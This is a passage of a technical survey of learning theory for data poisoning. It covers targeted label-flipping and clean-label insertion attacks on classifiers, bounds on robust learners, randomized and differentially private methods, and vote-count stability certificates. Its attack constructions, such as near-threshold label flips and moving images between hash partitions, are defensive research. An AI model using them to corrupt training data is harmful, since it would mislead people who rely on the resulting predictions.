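### One input, two possible labels

Suppose some of the bank's applicants have no credit history, so their records all look alike, and a share p of them repay. Predicting whether the next one will repay is like predicting the toss of a biased coin from earlier tosses. The best fixed prediction is 1 (repay) if p is above 1/2 and 0 if below, so OPT is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Without an adversary, predicting the majority of past labels gives an error close to OPT.

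Suppose n = 10,000 and p = 1/2. The number of repaid loans is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the next applicant will repay, the adversary flips 1s to 0s until the 0s are in the majority. With 150 flips, it fails only if more than 5,150 borrowers repaid, which happens about once in 700 samples. If the applicant will default, it flips 0s to 1s instead. The adversary raises the error from 50% to 99.9% by changing 1.5% of the labels.

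The attack relies on knowing the applicant's true label. An adversary who knew only that the applicant had no credit history could not raise the error above 50%, because the altered data would be independent of whether this applicant repays.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness at some bias. Let α(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after training on clean labels with bias p. If p = 0, every label is 0 and predicting 1 is always wrong, so α(0) must be 0. Likewise, α(1) must be 1. Since α is a polynomial in p, it is continuous and equals 1/2 at some bias q. At that bias, the learner predicts 0 on half of all samples and 1 on the other half, and by concentration of measure, nearly every sample is within about √n changes of both halves.

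In the version of the inequality that Hanneke and colleagues use, √(n · ln(2n)) changes force the wrong prediction with probability at least 1 − 1/n. That is 315 changes for n = 10,000 (3.15% of the data) and 3,809 for n = 1,000,000 (0.38%). Because this number grows more slowly than n, a deterministic learner cannot learn agnostically under every sublinear budget. The subsampling learner of Gao and colleagues can, but it depends on random bits.

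Budgets well below √n do little harm. With ten flips and 10,000 labels, the adversary can reverse the majority on about 17% of samples, which raises the error to about 58%. With a million labels, ten flips raise it only to about 51%.

### Twice OPT, or close to one

Hanneke and colleagues state in their theorem that the risk is at least 2 · OPT, apart from small terms. Chornomaz and colleagues describe the same result as an error close to 1. Both descriptions follow from the proof.

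The adversary in the proof has a budget of about η′n changes on top of the √n or so above. If q is at most 1/2, it sets the true bias η′ below q (or to 0 if q is smaller than η′), so OPT is at most 1/2 − η′. It then turns about η′n labels from 0 to 1, which makes the sample look as if it came from a coin of bias q, and uses the remaining changes to force the wrong prediction. The error is at least 1 − O(1/n), and since 1 is at least 2 · OPT + 2η′, the error is at least

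2 · OPT + 2η′ − O(1/n).

This form is easy to compare with guarantees of the type C · OPT, because it shows that C must be at least 2 for a deterministic learner. But it understates the damage on a single noisy input, where the learner does much worse than guessing.

The factor of two is more informative when noisy inputs are a small part of the population. Suppose 2% of applicants have no credit history and half of them repay, while everyone else is predictable. OPT is then 1%, and given enough data, an adversary can spoil the prediction for nearly all of the 2%.

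### What a deterministic learner can guarantee

A deterministic learner can still do well if OPT is small. The simplest way is to treat the noise as additional poisoning. About an OPT fraction of the examples contradict the best hypothesis, so a learner that tolerates a poisoning rate of η + OPT in the realizable case has a risk of order d(η + OPT). The factor of d on OPT makes this guarantee useless for most classes.

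Hanneke and colleagues avoid this by running Stable Partition and Vote with a different ordinary learner, a version of the one-inclusion graph learner for noisy labels due to Philip Long. Its average error on m clean examples is at most C · (OPT + d/m) for some constant C. The proof from the realizable case then bounds the adversarial risk by

6C · OPT + 42C · dη.

They give no value for C, but it must be at least 1, because otherwise the error would fall below OPT on large samples. The factor in front of OPT is therefore at least 6.

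They leave the best possible factor open. A learner can bring it close to 2 with an additive term of order √(dη). Suppose it splits the training data into 100 parts for every change in the adversary's budget and trains an agnostic learner on each part. The adversary can then change at most 1% of the votes. By the one-half threshold used in the realizable case, the risk is at most the average error of one model divided by 0.49, or about 2.04 times that error. Each model's error is at most OPT plus a term of order √(dη), because each part has about 1/(100η) examples. Using more parts brings the factor closer to 2 but increases the additive term.

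### Majority vote on a random subsample

The full majority vote is fragile because its prediction switches abruptly when the share of labels equal to 1 passes 50%. Chornomaz and colleagues make this switch gradual by taking the majority of a random subsample of about 1/η labels.

For η = 0.01%, the subsample has 10,000 labels. The adversary has changed one label in 10,000, so the subsample contains one changed label on average. A single label can change the majority only if the other labels are almost tied, which happens about 0.8% of the time when labels are fair coin flips. An adversary that cannot see the random bits can therefore raise the error only from 50% to about 50.8%.

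The subsample also makes the learner slightly less accurate. If p is 50.5%, for example, the majority of 10,000 labels is sometimes 0. With both effects included, the excess error (the risk minus OPT) stays below about 0.9% for every p when n is large. In general, it is of order √η.

A majority vote over all the data does worse as the dataset grows. At the same poisoning rate, the adversary can flip n/10,000 labels, while one label's lead over the other in a fair sample grows only like √n. Once n is well above 100 million, the adversary can nearly always reverse the majority.

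### Why the error cannot fall below √η

No learner can do better than order √η for the coin. Let F(p) be the probability that a randomized learner predicts 1 after training on clean labels with bias p, and again take η = 0.01%.

If F(0.51) is below 3/4, the learner predicts 0 more than a quarter of the time when p = 0.51. Each such prediction is wrong with probability 51% instead of 49%, so the excess error is at least 0.5% even without an attack. The same bound on excess error holds at p = 0.49 if F(0.49) is above 1/4.

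Otherwise, F rises by at least 1/2 between 49% and 51%. If we divide this interval into 100 steps of 0.02 percentage points, F rises by at least 0.005 in at least one of them. The adversary sets the true bias to the middle of that step. It then flips labels to make the sample look as if it came from the lower end of the step when the test label is 1, and from the upper end when the test label is 0. Either shift requires flipping a fraction η of the labels on average. The excess error is at least half the rise in F, so it is at least 0.25%, or √η/4.

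The number of flips is random and may exceed ηn. To handle this, Chornomaz and colleagues first study an adversary who shifts the distribution before the sample is drawn. They then double the budget, which covers nearly all fluctuations and changes only the constants.

For a class of VC dimension d, the adversary picks d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, makes them equally likely, and gives each its own coin. It can then use its whole budget on the coin being tested, changing a fraction dη of that coin's labels. This suggests an excess error of order √(dη).

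But the learner may be able to infer one coin's bias from the other coins. The adversary has to fix all the biases before it knows which coin the test will use. If it gave every coin the same bias, the learner could pool the labels of all d coins, and the adversary would again control only a share η of the relevant data. The excess error could then be as low as √η. Other fixed patterns of biases could also allow this kind of inference.

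Chornomaz and colleagues prevent this by drawing each bias independently, so a learner can't infer anything about the tested coin from the others. They choose a distribution that is hard for every learner. With probability 1/2, the bias is one of two values roughly √(dη) above and below 1/2. Otherwise, it comes from an evenly spaced grid between them. A learner whose F rises too little does badly at the two outer values, and one whose F rises enough to do well there is vulnerable on the grid. If dη is below 1 and n is at least (6/η) · ln(64/√(dη)), the excess error averaged over these random biases is at least √(dη)/36, so for any given learner, at least one fixed set of biases produces that much excess error.

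Noise can therefore make targeted poisoning much more harmful. When dη = 0.01%, the unavoidable error is of order 0.01% in the realizable case, but the unavoidable excess error is of order 1% in the agnostic case.

### Choosing a hypothesis at random

The √(dη) rate is harder to get by subsampling for other classes. An ordinary learner may change its prediction when a single example in the subsample changes, so the proof has to count every subsample with a changed example as a failure. With subsamples of k examples, the excess error is of order √(d/k) + kη. The best choice of k makes this (dη)^(1/3), which is 1% when dη is one in a million, compared with 0.1% for √(dη).

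Chornomaz and colleagues instead let the learner use all the data but choose its hypothesis at random. Write L_S(h) for the share of the sample that h mislabels. For a finite class H, the learner draws each h with probability proportional to

exp(−t · L_S(h)), where t = √(ln |H| / η).

If t were zero, the learner would be equally likely to choose any hypothesis. As t grows, it comes closer to always choosing the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements, which is as fragile as the full majority vote.

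With the 59,049 "and" rules on ten attributes and η = 0.01%, t ≈ 331. A rule that mislabels one percentage point more of the sample than the best rule is then about 27 times less likely to be drawn. There may be many bad rules, but there are at most |H|, so the learner's average error on the sample exceeds the best rule's by at most ln |H| / t, or 3.3 percentage points.

The adversary can change L_S(h) by at most η for any rule, so each weight, and the sum of the weights, changes by at most a factor of e^(tη). The probability of drawing any particular rule therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(2tη), about 7% here, so the probability of predicting 1 at the test point moves by at most about 3.3 percentage points. (Chornomaz and colleagues use a cruder estimate, which gives 13 points.) Apart from sampling error, which shrinks as n grows, the excess error is at most about 6.6%, or 2√(η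 · ln |H|).

### Reducing an infinite class to a finite one

This bound is infinite for thresholds and other infinite classes. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore replace the class with a finite *cover*, a set that contains a close substitute for every hypothesis. Their learner splits the sample in half and works as follows:

1. Pick about k = ½√(d/η) random examples from the first half.
2. Keep one hypothesis for each way the class can label those k examples.
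3. Choose among the kept hypotheses by exponential sampling on the second half.

Thresholds can label k distinct inputs in only k + 1 ways. A class of VC dimension d can label them in at most (ek/d)^d ways when k is larger than d + 1. The logarithm of this number is at most d ln(ek/d), so d can replace ln |H| in the error bound, up to a logarithmic factor.

A cover is useful only if its substitutes are close to the hypotheses they replace. Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019), in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, proved that about d/ε random examples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough for every hypothesis to have a substitute that disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The standard argument needs d/ε² examples. They wanted to reduce how much public data a learner needs when the rest of its data is private.

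Building the cover from fewer examples makes it less likely to include one the adversary changed. With ε = √(dη), the standard argument would need 1/η examples, of which the adversary would have changed at least one on average. With ½√(d/η) examples, the chance of including a changed one is at most √(dη), even if the adversary uses its whole budget on the first half.

### The connection with differential privacy

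Exponential sampling comes from research on *differential privacy*, which limits how much an algorithm can reveal about any one person's record. Its strictest form requires that changing one record change the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. For exponential sampling, that factor is at most e^(2t/n) when one example changes. Multiplying the factors for ηn changes gives at most e^(2tη), the figure used above. Privacy researchers call this *group privacy*.

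Protecting a single prediction is easier than keeping a whole model private. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, point out that thresholds on the real line, despite having d = 1, cannot be learned from any finite number of examples if the entire model must be differentially private. They require only *uniform stability*, which means that replacing one example changes the probability of predicting 1 at any input by at most γ.

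Their learner also builds a cover from a random subsample and then uses exponential sampling. Without an adversary, it needs about d/(γα) + d/α² examples, up to logarithms, to reach excess error α. They remark that such stability gives some protection against targeted poisoning, and we can calculate how much. If γ is about d/(αn), changing ηn examples shifts the prediction probability by at most about dη/α. The total excess error is therefore about α + dη/α, which is smallest when α = √(dη). Their theorem already implies the √(dη) rate, up to logarithms, as long as the adversary cannot see the random bits.

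### How large the bounds are

Chornomaz and colleagues give an explicit upper bound of 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)) on the excess error, for dη < 1/4 and n ≥ 1/η. The table compares it with their lower bound.

| dη | √(dη) | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 368% | 0.03% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 53% | 0.003% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.01% | 7% | 0.0003% |

A learner that ignores the data and tosses a fair coin has a risk of 50% under any attack. The upper bound is therefore useful only if it is below 50% − OPT, which requires dη to be less than about nine in ten million. For a class with d = 10, the last row corresponds to one changed example in a billion, and the theorem then needs at least a billion examples.

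The constants are partly an artefact of the proof. When dη is 0.00000001, the separate terms in the proof add up to about 3% instead of 7%, nearly all of it from the cover. For the coin, which needs no cover, the subsampled majority has an excess error of about 0.9% at η = 0.01%, while the general bound gives 368%.

The deterministic guarantee of 6C · OPT + 42C · dη is better when OPT is small compared with √(dη), and the published constants widen the range where it is better. If C had its smallest possible value, 1, the deterministic bound in the last row of the table would be almost exactly 6 · OPT, which is less than OPT + 7% when OPT is below about 1.4%. A larger C would lower this cutoff.

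Randomized learning is better when the labels are noisier and the poisoning rate is very small. With OPT = 4% and dη = 10⁻¹⁰, the randomized learner's risk is at most about 4.9%, while the deterministic bound is at least 24%.

The best rate for intermediate noise may be lower than either guarantee. The distributions behind the lower bound have OPT close to 1/2. If the coins instead make up only a share s of the population and all other labels are certain, OPT is about s/2. The adversary can then change a share dη/s of the tested coin's labels, which forces an excess error of order s · √(dη/s), or √(OPT · dη). For OPT = 1% and dη = 0.000001, this is about 0.01%, compared with 0.1% for √(dη).

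### Random bits that the adversary can see

These guarantees do not require secret random bits, because Chornomaz and colleagues can convert any learner into one whose risk under public randomness is no higher than the original's under private randomness.

The earlier learner trains on one of ten blocks picked at random, so an adversary with a budget of one who doesn't know the block can fool it only 10% of the time. The converted learner trains a model on every block and computes the share of models that predict 1. It then draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 if r is at most that share.

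If all ten models correctly predict 1, one bad example lowers the share to 0.9. The adversary then succeeds only if r is above 0.9, which still has a probability of 10%. Seeing r lets the adversary know whether its attack will work, but doesn't help it find a better one. Whatever r is, the best poisoned sample makes the share as low as possible when the true label is 1 and as high as possible when it is 0.

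Once r is fixed, the converted learner is deterministic, so it must fail at some distribution, but which one depends on r. For the coin with η = 0.01%, a learner converted from the subsampled majority switches its prediction when the share of 1 labels reaches 50% if r = 0.5, and about 50.5% if r = 0.84. The adversary has to choose the bias before the learner draws r, and can then change the share of 1 labels by only 0.01 percentage points, so for most values of r it can't move the share to the switching point.

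The order of events therefore still matters. If a bank published r and used it for years, an adversary could look for a group of applicants whose repayment rate is at the switching point, and the guarantee would not cover that group.

The conversion can also make a proper learner improper. The converted learner uses the same r for every input, so it predicts 1 wherever the original learner predicts 1 with probability at least r. For thresholds, the result is still a threshold. But if the original learner chooses between two separate intervals with equal probability, the converted learner predicts 1 on both intervals when r is at most 1/2, and their union is not an interval. The exponential-sampling learner is proper only in the version that outputs the hypothesis it draws, and that version needs hidden random bits.

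### More data from the same distribution

In the lower bound of √(dη)/36, the bad distribution can depend on n. Without poisoning, an agnostic learner's excess error falls to zero on every fixed distribution as the amount of data grows.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that this is impossible under a fixed poisoning rate. For every learner, there is a single distribution on which the adversary forces an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes n. The argument from the realizable case carries over because their construction uses about 1/√(dη) possible biases for each coin, a number that does not depend on n.

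## Adversaries who may only add correctly labelled examples

The adversaries in the previous sections could delete or alter genuine examples. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary who can only add examples, each with its true label. Someone who cannot falsify a bank's records might still influence them by steering chosen borrowers to the bank, which then records their loans accurately. This model of the adversary follows experiments in which correctly labelled training images made neural networks misclassify one chosen image.

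The adversary knows the sample S, the test point x and the *target* h*, the hypothesis in the class that labels every input correctly. It may add as many examples as it likes. The *attackable rate* is

atk(S) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ L(S ∪ A)(x) ≠ y for some finite set A of examples labelled by h* ],

which is the adversarial risk for this attack with an unlimited budget. If the learner is randomized, the adversary does not see its random bits. A class is *robustly learnable* if it is PAC learnable under this attack. The definition covers only the realizable case, because it is unclear what a correct label would be when labels are noisy.

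Adding correctly labelled examples cannot much increase the overall error of a learner that fits all its data. Its output still fits the n genuine examples, and when n is large, every hypothesis that fits them is accurate. For the bank's thresholds, only the roughly 0.2% of individual applicants who fall in the gap between the two labels are at risk, and a million extra correctly labelled records would only narrow that gap.

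### How true examples mislead

Interval learners can be more vulnerable. Suppose every input between 0 and 1 has label 0, and the learner predicts 1 on the longest open interval that fits the data. With 1,000 examples drawn uniformly at random, the longest gap between neighbours averages about 0.75% of the line, so the error is below 1%. But the adversary can add examples in the other gaps until the one around the test point x is the longest, and the learner then mislabels x. If that gap has length 0.002, fewer than 500 additions are enough. This works for every point outside the sample, so the attackable rate is 100%. A learner that outputs the shortest interval containing all the 1s would output an empty interval here, and no correctly labelled example could make it wrong.

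A support vector machine has a similar weakness. Suppose points (u, z) in the plane have true label 1 above the line z = −0.1 and 0 below it. The sample has examples labelled 1 at (0, 0) and examples labelled 0 at (0, −1), so the machine puts its boundary halfway between them, at z = −0.5, and correctly assigns 1 to the test point (1, 0). The adversary then adds one example at (1, −0.2), just below the test point, with its true label 0. The separating line that is as far as possible from all three locations is now z = 0.8u − 0.5. At u = 1 this line has height 0.3, so the test point is below it and is misclassified as 0.

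A genuine example near the test point would have held the boundary in place. A modest sample usually contains one in the plane, but usually not in many dimensions. Blum and colleagues proved that in m dimensions, a support vector machine can need at least e^(m/128)/(768ε) examples to keep its average attackable rate at ε, even if the adversary adds only one example and no genuine input lies within 1/16 of the true boundary. For ε = 1%, that is about 800,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions and two billion in 3,000. Without an attack, about 200,000 and 300,000 examples, respectively, guarantee an average error of 1%.

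### Classes that unlimited additions cannot harm

For some learners, correctly labelled examples can only correct mistakes. One such learner learns the 59,049 "and" rules on ten attributes. It starts with a rule that requires all ten attributes and all ten negations, then deletes every condition that some example with label 1 violates. A correctly labelled example with label 1 satisfies every condition in the target, so the learner never deletes a condition that belongs there. Its rule is always at least as strict as the target, and adding correctly labelled examples can only relax it towards the target. The attackable rate therefore equals the ordinary error, and the learner needs no more than the 312 examples that were enough without an adversary.

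The same argument works for every *intersection-closed* class, such as intervals or axis-parallel boxes. A class is intersection-closed if, for any two of its hypotheses, it also contains a hypothesis that labels 1 exactly the inputs they both label 1. The learner labels an input 1 only if every hypothesis that fits the data does, and (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/ε examples suffice.

Every class with d = 1 is also robustly learnable, and 2 ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough (185 for ε = 5% and δ = 1%). The learner, which Blum and colleagues take from Shai Ben-David, fixes any hypothesis f in the class as its default. It places x before x′ if every hypothesis that disagrees with f at x′ also disagrees with f at x. The inputs where the target disagrees with f then form a single chain. If two of these inputs were unordered, one hypothesis would disagree with f at the first but not the second, and another at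 the second but not the first. These two hypotheses, f and the target would together label the pair in all four ways, which is impossible when d = 1.

The learner finds the last input along the chain where the data contradict f, reverses f up to that input and keeps f everywhere else. It never reverses f wrongly, and adding correctly labelled examples can only move the stopping point further along the chain. The bank's default is "refuse everyone", so it puts the cutoff at the lowest-ranked borrower known to have repaid.

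In classes with a finite *star number*, any learner that fits its data is safe. The star number is the largest s for which the class contains a hypothesis and s variants of it, each differing from it at a different one of s points and agreeing with it at the rest. An adversary can only cause errors at points where hypotheses that fit the genuine sample still disagree, and a finite star number makes the probability of such points shrink as the sample grows. Thresholds have star number 2. Intervals have an infinite star number, because the class contains the empty interval and a tiny interval around each point, so the choice of learner matters for intervals but not for thresholds.

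Requiring a learner to be proper, meaning that it must choose a hypothesis from the class, can itself make the learner vulnerable. Suppose there are k inputs and k hypotheses, each assigning 1 to a different single input. The target assigns 1 to input i, and D is uniform over the others, so every genuine example has label 0. To attack an input j that is missing from the sample, the adversary adds every input except i and j, all correctly labelled 0. A proper learner that fits this data must assign 1 to either i or j, and the data don't determine which. If the target is chosen at random, the learner is wrong at j half the time. With at most (k − 1)/2 examples, at least half of the possible test inputs are missing from the sample, so the average attackable rate is at least 1/4. An improper learner could avoid this attack by assigning 0 to both i and j.

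A class with arbitrarily large structures of this kind has an infinite *hollow star number*. Blum and colleagues showed that no deterministic proper learner is robust for such a class, even one that does not always fit its data.

### Why linear classifiers fail

Halfspaces whose boundary need not pass through the origin are not robustly learnable in two or more dimensions. The proof is simplest in three dimensions, if the boundary of a halfspace may have either label.

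A plane at distance 1/2 from the centre of a unit sphere cuts the sphere in a circle, and D is uniform over that circle. The target gives the circle one label and everything on the centre's side of the plane the other. The position of the plane and the choice of labels are random. Without an attack, this is trivial to learn, because one example reveals the label of every input that D can produce. Given a test point x on the circle, the adversary does the following:

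1. It rotates the circle by half a turn about the line through x and the centre of the sphere. This gives a second circle that touches the first only at x.
2. It rotates every training example in the same way, gives it the opposite label and adds it to the data.

Apart from x, the second circle lies on the centre's side of the plane, so the added labels are correct. The learner now receives n examples on each circle, and the labels on one circle are the opposite of those on the other. If the original examples had come from the second circle, the same attack would have added the examples on the first circle and produced the same data. The two cases are equally likely and x has a different label in each, so every learner is wrong at x half the time, however large n is. Improper outputs and hidden random bits do not help.

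Halfspaces normally give their boundary one fixed label. Blum and colleagues account for this by shifting the boundary very slightly for one of the two kinds of target. They also give a more delicate construction in two dimensions, where the adversary reflects points across a line.

### What a margin buys

The circle attack needs inputs on the boundary. Suppose instead that all inputs lie in the unit ball in m dimensions and that D produces none within distance γ/2 of the boundary. A learner can then cover the space with small balls and give each test point the label of any example in the same ball. If the balls are small enough, no ball containing a possible input crosses the boundary. All correctly labelled examples in such a ball have the same label, so adding more of them cannot mislead the learner.

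This learner needs an example in nearly every ball that matters. The published sample size is

n = (2/γ)^m · (m ln(2/γ) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With γ = 1/8, the first factor is 4,096 in three dimensions and about a trillion in ten. (The proof uses balls of radius γ/2. These are slightly too large if the adversary may add examples inside the margin, since one ball could then contain true examples of both labels. Halving the radius repairs the argument but makes the base of the power larger.)

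For γ = 1/8 and m > 256 dimensions, every learner needs a number of examples exponential in m on some distribution, at least about e^((m−1)/128)/(192ε). The adversary again adds a mirror image of each genuine example with the opposite label. That label is correct only if the image falls on the other side of the boundary. A genuine example close to x has an image that is also close to x and on the same side, which blocks the attack. A random direction in m dimensions has a component above 1/8 towards x with probability at most e^(−m/128), so a sample needs on the order of e^(m/128) examples before it is likely to contain such an example.

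In the plane, a learner that runs a binary search over the boundary's direction needs far fewer examples. It stops at the first direction in which some line fits the data. The target determines the path of this search, so added examples can only make it run longer. Each extra step exposes few points, and after about log₂(64/γ) steps the margin leaves none exposed. For γ = 0.001, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the guarantee requires about 220,000 examples, compared with 1.6 billion for the covering learner.

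### A limited number of additions

If the adversary can add at most b examples, every class of finite VC dimension d is learnable. The learner again partitions the sample and takes a vote, this time with 10b + 1 random blocks. It needs on the order of db/ε examples, apart from a logarithmic factor and a term for δ. For some classes, every learner needs on the order of db/ε examples.

With η = b/n, the attackable rate is therefore of order dη, up to the logarithm, as it is for replacements. The lower-bound construction uses many separate spheres, each with a hidden circle. Each circle has so little probability that usually at most b examples fall on it, and the adversary can rotate these as before. Because the voting learner also tolerates false labels, Blum and colleagues conclude that requiring correct labels does not make a limited attack fundamentally easier to resist in the worst case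 over classes of a given d.

### Robust learners are optimal learners

Many learners that fit their data have an error of order (ln n)/n on some distributions, while the best possible error is of order 1/n. Blum and colleagues proved that if a deterministic learner's attackable rate falls to zero at any guaranteed speed, however slow, then its attackable rate, and therefore its error, must be of order 1/n.

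The proof uses the fact that more true examples can only shrink the set of attackable points, since the adversary could have added those examples itself. Let a be the attackable rate after the first n/2 examples. About an/2 of the remaining examples fall in the attackable set, and they form a random sample from it. Applied to this set alone, the learner's guarantee implies that if an/2 exceeds some constant K, at most a quarter of the set stays attackable. Doubling the data then divides the rate by at least four, which is faster than 1/n. This continues until the rate is about 2K/n, and from then on it stays of that order. (The full proof also handles the small probability that a sample is unrepresentative.)

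The learner that outputs the longest interval has an error of order (ln n)/n, so the theorem alone shows that it cannot be robust. However, optimal error does not guarantee robustness, because support vector machines reach the optimal rate of 1/n for halfspaces, yet no learner is robust for halfspaces without a margin.

### Additions compared with replacements

An adversary who can replace every training example defeats any learner on almost any class. An adversary who can add any number of correctly labelled examples does no harm on some classes but prevents learning on others, and the VC dimension d does not determine which. For example, boxes in fifty dimensions are safe with d = 100, but halfspaces in the plane are vulnerable with d = 3.

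The safe classes are safe partly because the adversary cannot remove genuine examples. The concentration attacks described earlier also use only correctly labelled examples, but they replace genuine ones. An adversary who could do this against the "and" rules could remove the examples that led the learner to delete an unnecessary condition. The learner would then keep that condition and wrongly assign 0 to inputs that fail it.

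Blum and colleagues left open exactly which classes are robustly learnable. Their attacks all add at most n examples, and they conjecture that an unlimited budget is essentially no more powerful than a budget of n.

### Predicting in sequence with the option to abstain

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied correctly labelled insertions when a learner predicts one input after another. In each of T rounds:

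1. The adversary decides whether to insert an input of its choice or let chance draw one from D.
2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and predicts 0, predicts 1 or abstains.
3. The learner sees the true label.

Every wrong prediction counts as an error, and so does abstaining on a genuine input, but abstaining on an inserted input does not. Without this option, the learner could not learn even thresholds, because the adversary could keep inserting inputs from the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie.

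If the learner knows D, it can do almost as well as without insertions. Goel and colleagues gave a learner with total error of order d² ln T, however many inputs the adversary inserts. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the number of mistakes to order d ln T. Let V be the set of hypotheses that fit all labels so far, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V can label k random draws from D in every possible way. Their learner measures its remaining uncertainty by

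Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + β ρ₁(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V),

where ρ₀ is 1 and β is a parameter. For each new input x, it computes what Θ would become under either label. If both values are above ¾ Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

Each mistake reduces Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so there are at most d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes.

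To bound the abstentions, suppose V can label k draws in every way both when x has label 0 and when it has label 1. V can then label those k draws and x together in every way. When x is genuine, the sum of the two new values of Θ therefore exceeds Θ(V) on average by at most βρ₂(V) + ρ₁(V) + …, where each term is 1/β times the next term of Θ(V). This average excess is at most Θ(V)/β. The learner abstains only if the excess is above Θ(V)/2, so by Markov's inequality it abstains on a genuine x with probability at most 2/β.

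For thresholds with T = β = 1,000,000, these bounds allow 48 mistakes and an average of two abstentions on genuine inputs, even if the adversary inserted most of the million inputs.

The error bounds are larger when the learner does not know D. For this case, Goel and colleagues gave learners with error of order √(T ln T) for classes with d = 1, and d√(T ln T) for boxes in d dimensions. A thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrected parts of their argument for unknown distributions. For known D, it also gave a learner for thresholds with randomly flipped labels.

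Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extended sublinear error to every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its insertions before the sequence starts. Under the same condition, Blanchard and colleagues showed that for any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep to order T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) abstentions on genuine inputs, and that for some classes no learner can improve on both. With d = 1 and a million rounds, setting α = 1/2 gives about a thousand of each, ignoring constant factors.

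If the adversary can react to the learner's past decisions, the known guarantees cover only some classes. For linear classifiers in m dimensions, they contain a term of order m⁵ ln⁵ T. Even with a constant of 1, this term is about 16 million in two dimensions when T is one million, so the guarantee becomes informative only for much longer sequences.

Linear classifiers are learnable in this setting because the adversary must decide on each insertion before it sees the next genuine input, so it cannot build the second circle around the test point. An adversary who knows the test point can defeat every learner for linear classifiers by adding examples. Blum and colleagues had asked whether abstaining on a small share of inputs would help against such an adversary, and the results for sequences do not answer that question.

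## Certificates that a prediction would not change

The results so far limit the share of test points that an adversary can spoil, but a bank cannot use them to check whether one particular decision is safe. For that it needs a stability certificate, which is a number k such that no k changes to the training data could alter the decision. Most certifying learners find k by counting votes.

### Counting votes

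Suppose the bank has 100,000 records and splits them into 700 consecutive parts, as Stable Partition and Vote does for a poisoning rate of 0.1%. For one applicant, 600 of the 700 models vote to approve the loan and 100 to refuse it. Replacing a record changes only one part, so it can switch at most one vote, and each switched vote shrinks the lead of 500 by two. After 249 replacements, the vote is still at least 351 to 349, but a 250th could produce a tie. The certificate is therefore k = 249, or about 0.25% of the records.

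If the winning label has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the certificate is

k = (v₁ − v₂ − 1)/2, rounded down.

This formula holds for any distribution and any way of training the models. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, so their certificates are sometimes larger by one.

If the adversary can also reorder the records, the learner has to hash them into parts, and one replacement can affect two parts instead of one. With 124 replacements, the adversary can switch at most 248 votes, so the predicted label still wins by at least 352 to 348. With 125, it can force a tie, so the certificate for the same vote falls to 124.

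The adversary can easily put its replacements in different parts. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of parts, so raising one pixel value by one moves the image to the next part.

An insertion or deletion changes only one part, so hashing still gives a certificate of 249 insertions or deletions. For label flips, Levine and Feizi sort the inputs without looking at the labels and assign them to the parts in turn. Flipping a label then leaves the example in the same part, so the certificate is 249 flips.

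Gao and colleagues use a slightly different formula, the number of votes for the winner minus half the number of models. Here it gives 600 − 350 = 250. By their convention, this means that 249 replacements are harmless, which is correct for consecutive parts. But they keep the same formula after they introduce hashing, where 125 replacements can be enough to change the prediction. Halving the formula corrects the certificate. Their hashed learner also ignores parts with too few examples, so a replacement can remove one model from the vote and add another. Each changes the lead by only one vote, so the halved formula still holds.

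Gao and colleagues also require the winner to have more than half of all votes. With ten classes, a label might win with 300 of 700 votes while the runner-up has 100. Their formula gives no certificate here, but comparing the winner with the runner-up certifies the prediction against k = 99 changes if each change affects only one part.

### What the bank learns from the number

If the adversary has already poisoned the bank's records by replacing at most k of them, the original records would have led to the same decision. That decision may still be wrong, and a wrong decision can have a large certificate if most of the models misjudge the applicant.

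An attack can also lower the certificate without changing the answer. Suppose the clean vote is 600 to 100 in consecutive parts, and the adversary replaces 200 records. The vote may then be 400 to 300, with a certificate of only 49. A bank that considers 200 replacements possible can no longer rely on the decision, even though the clean records would have produced the same one. A vote certificate can fall by up to b after b changes. To guarantee a certificate of at least b after an attack of up to b changes, the bank needs a clean certificate of at least 2b.

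With 450 replacements, the adversary could turn the vote into 150 to 550, and the wrong decision would have a certificate of 199. This does not violate the guarantee, because the adversary made more than 199 changes. But a large certificate is not evidence that the data is clean. The bank has to estimate the adversary's budget from something else, such as how many people can write to its database.

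Hanneke and colleagues note that Stable Partition and Vote gives most test points a certificate of about ηn, which is 100 here, but their proof implies a larger one. For a class with d = 3 and clean data, at least 87% of test points have at most 116 wrong votes out of 700, so their certificates are at least 233. After 100 replacements, those certificates are still at least 133, so the bank can verify that these predictions withstand the budget it planned for.

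### Measurements on images

Levine and Feizi applied Deep Partition Aggregation to neural networks in 2020. They tested it on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images of objects and animals in ten classes.

Vote certificates require each model to change only if its own part of the data changes. Neural network training usually also depends on the order of the examples and on random numbers, so Levine and Feizi sort the images within each part and fix the random seed. The resulting certificates are deterministic, with no probability of failure.

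They summarise their results by the median certificate, the largest k at which certified correctness is at least 50%. Wrong predictions count as failures at every k. In the table, "any change" means insertions and deletions, so a replacement counts as two changes.

| Data and attack | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Share of the training data |
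|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any change | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 | 0.75% |
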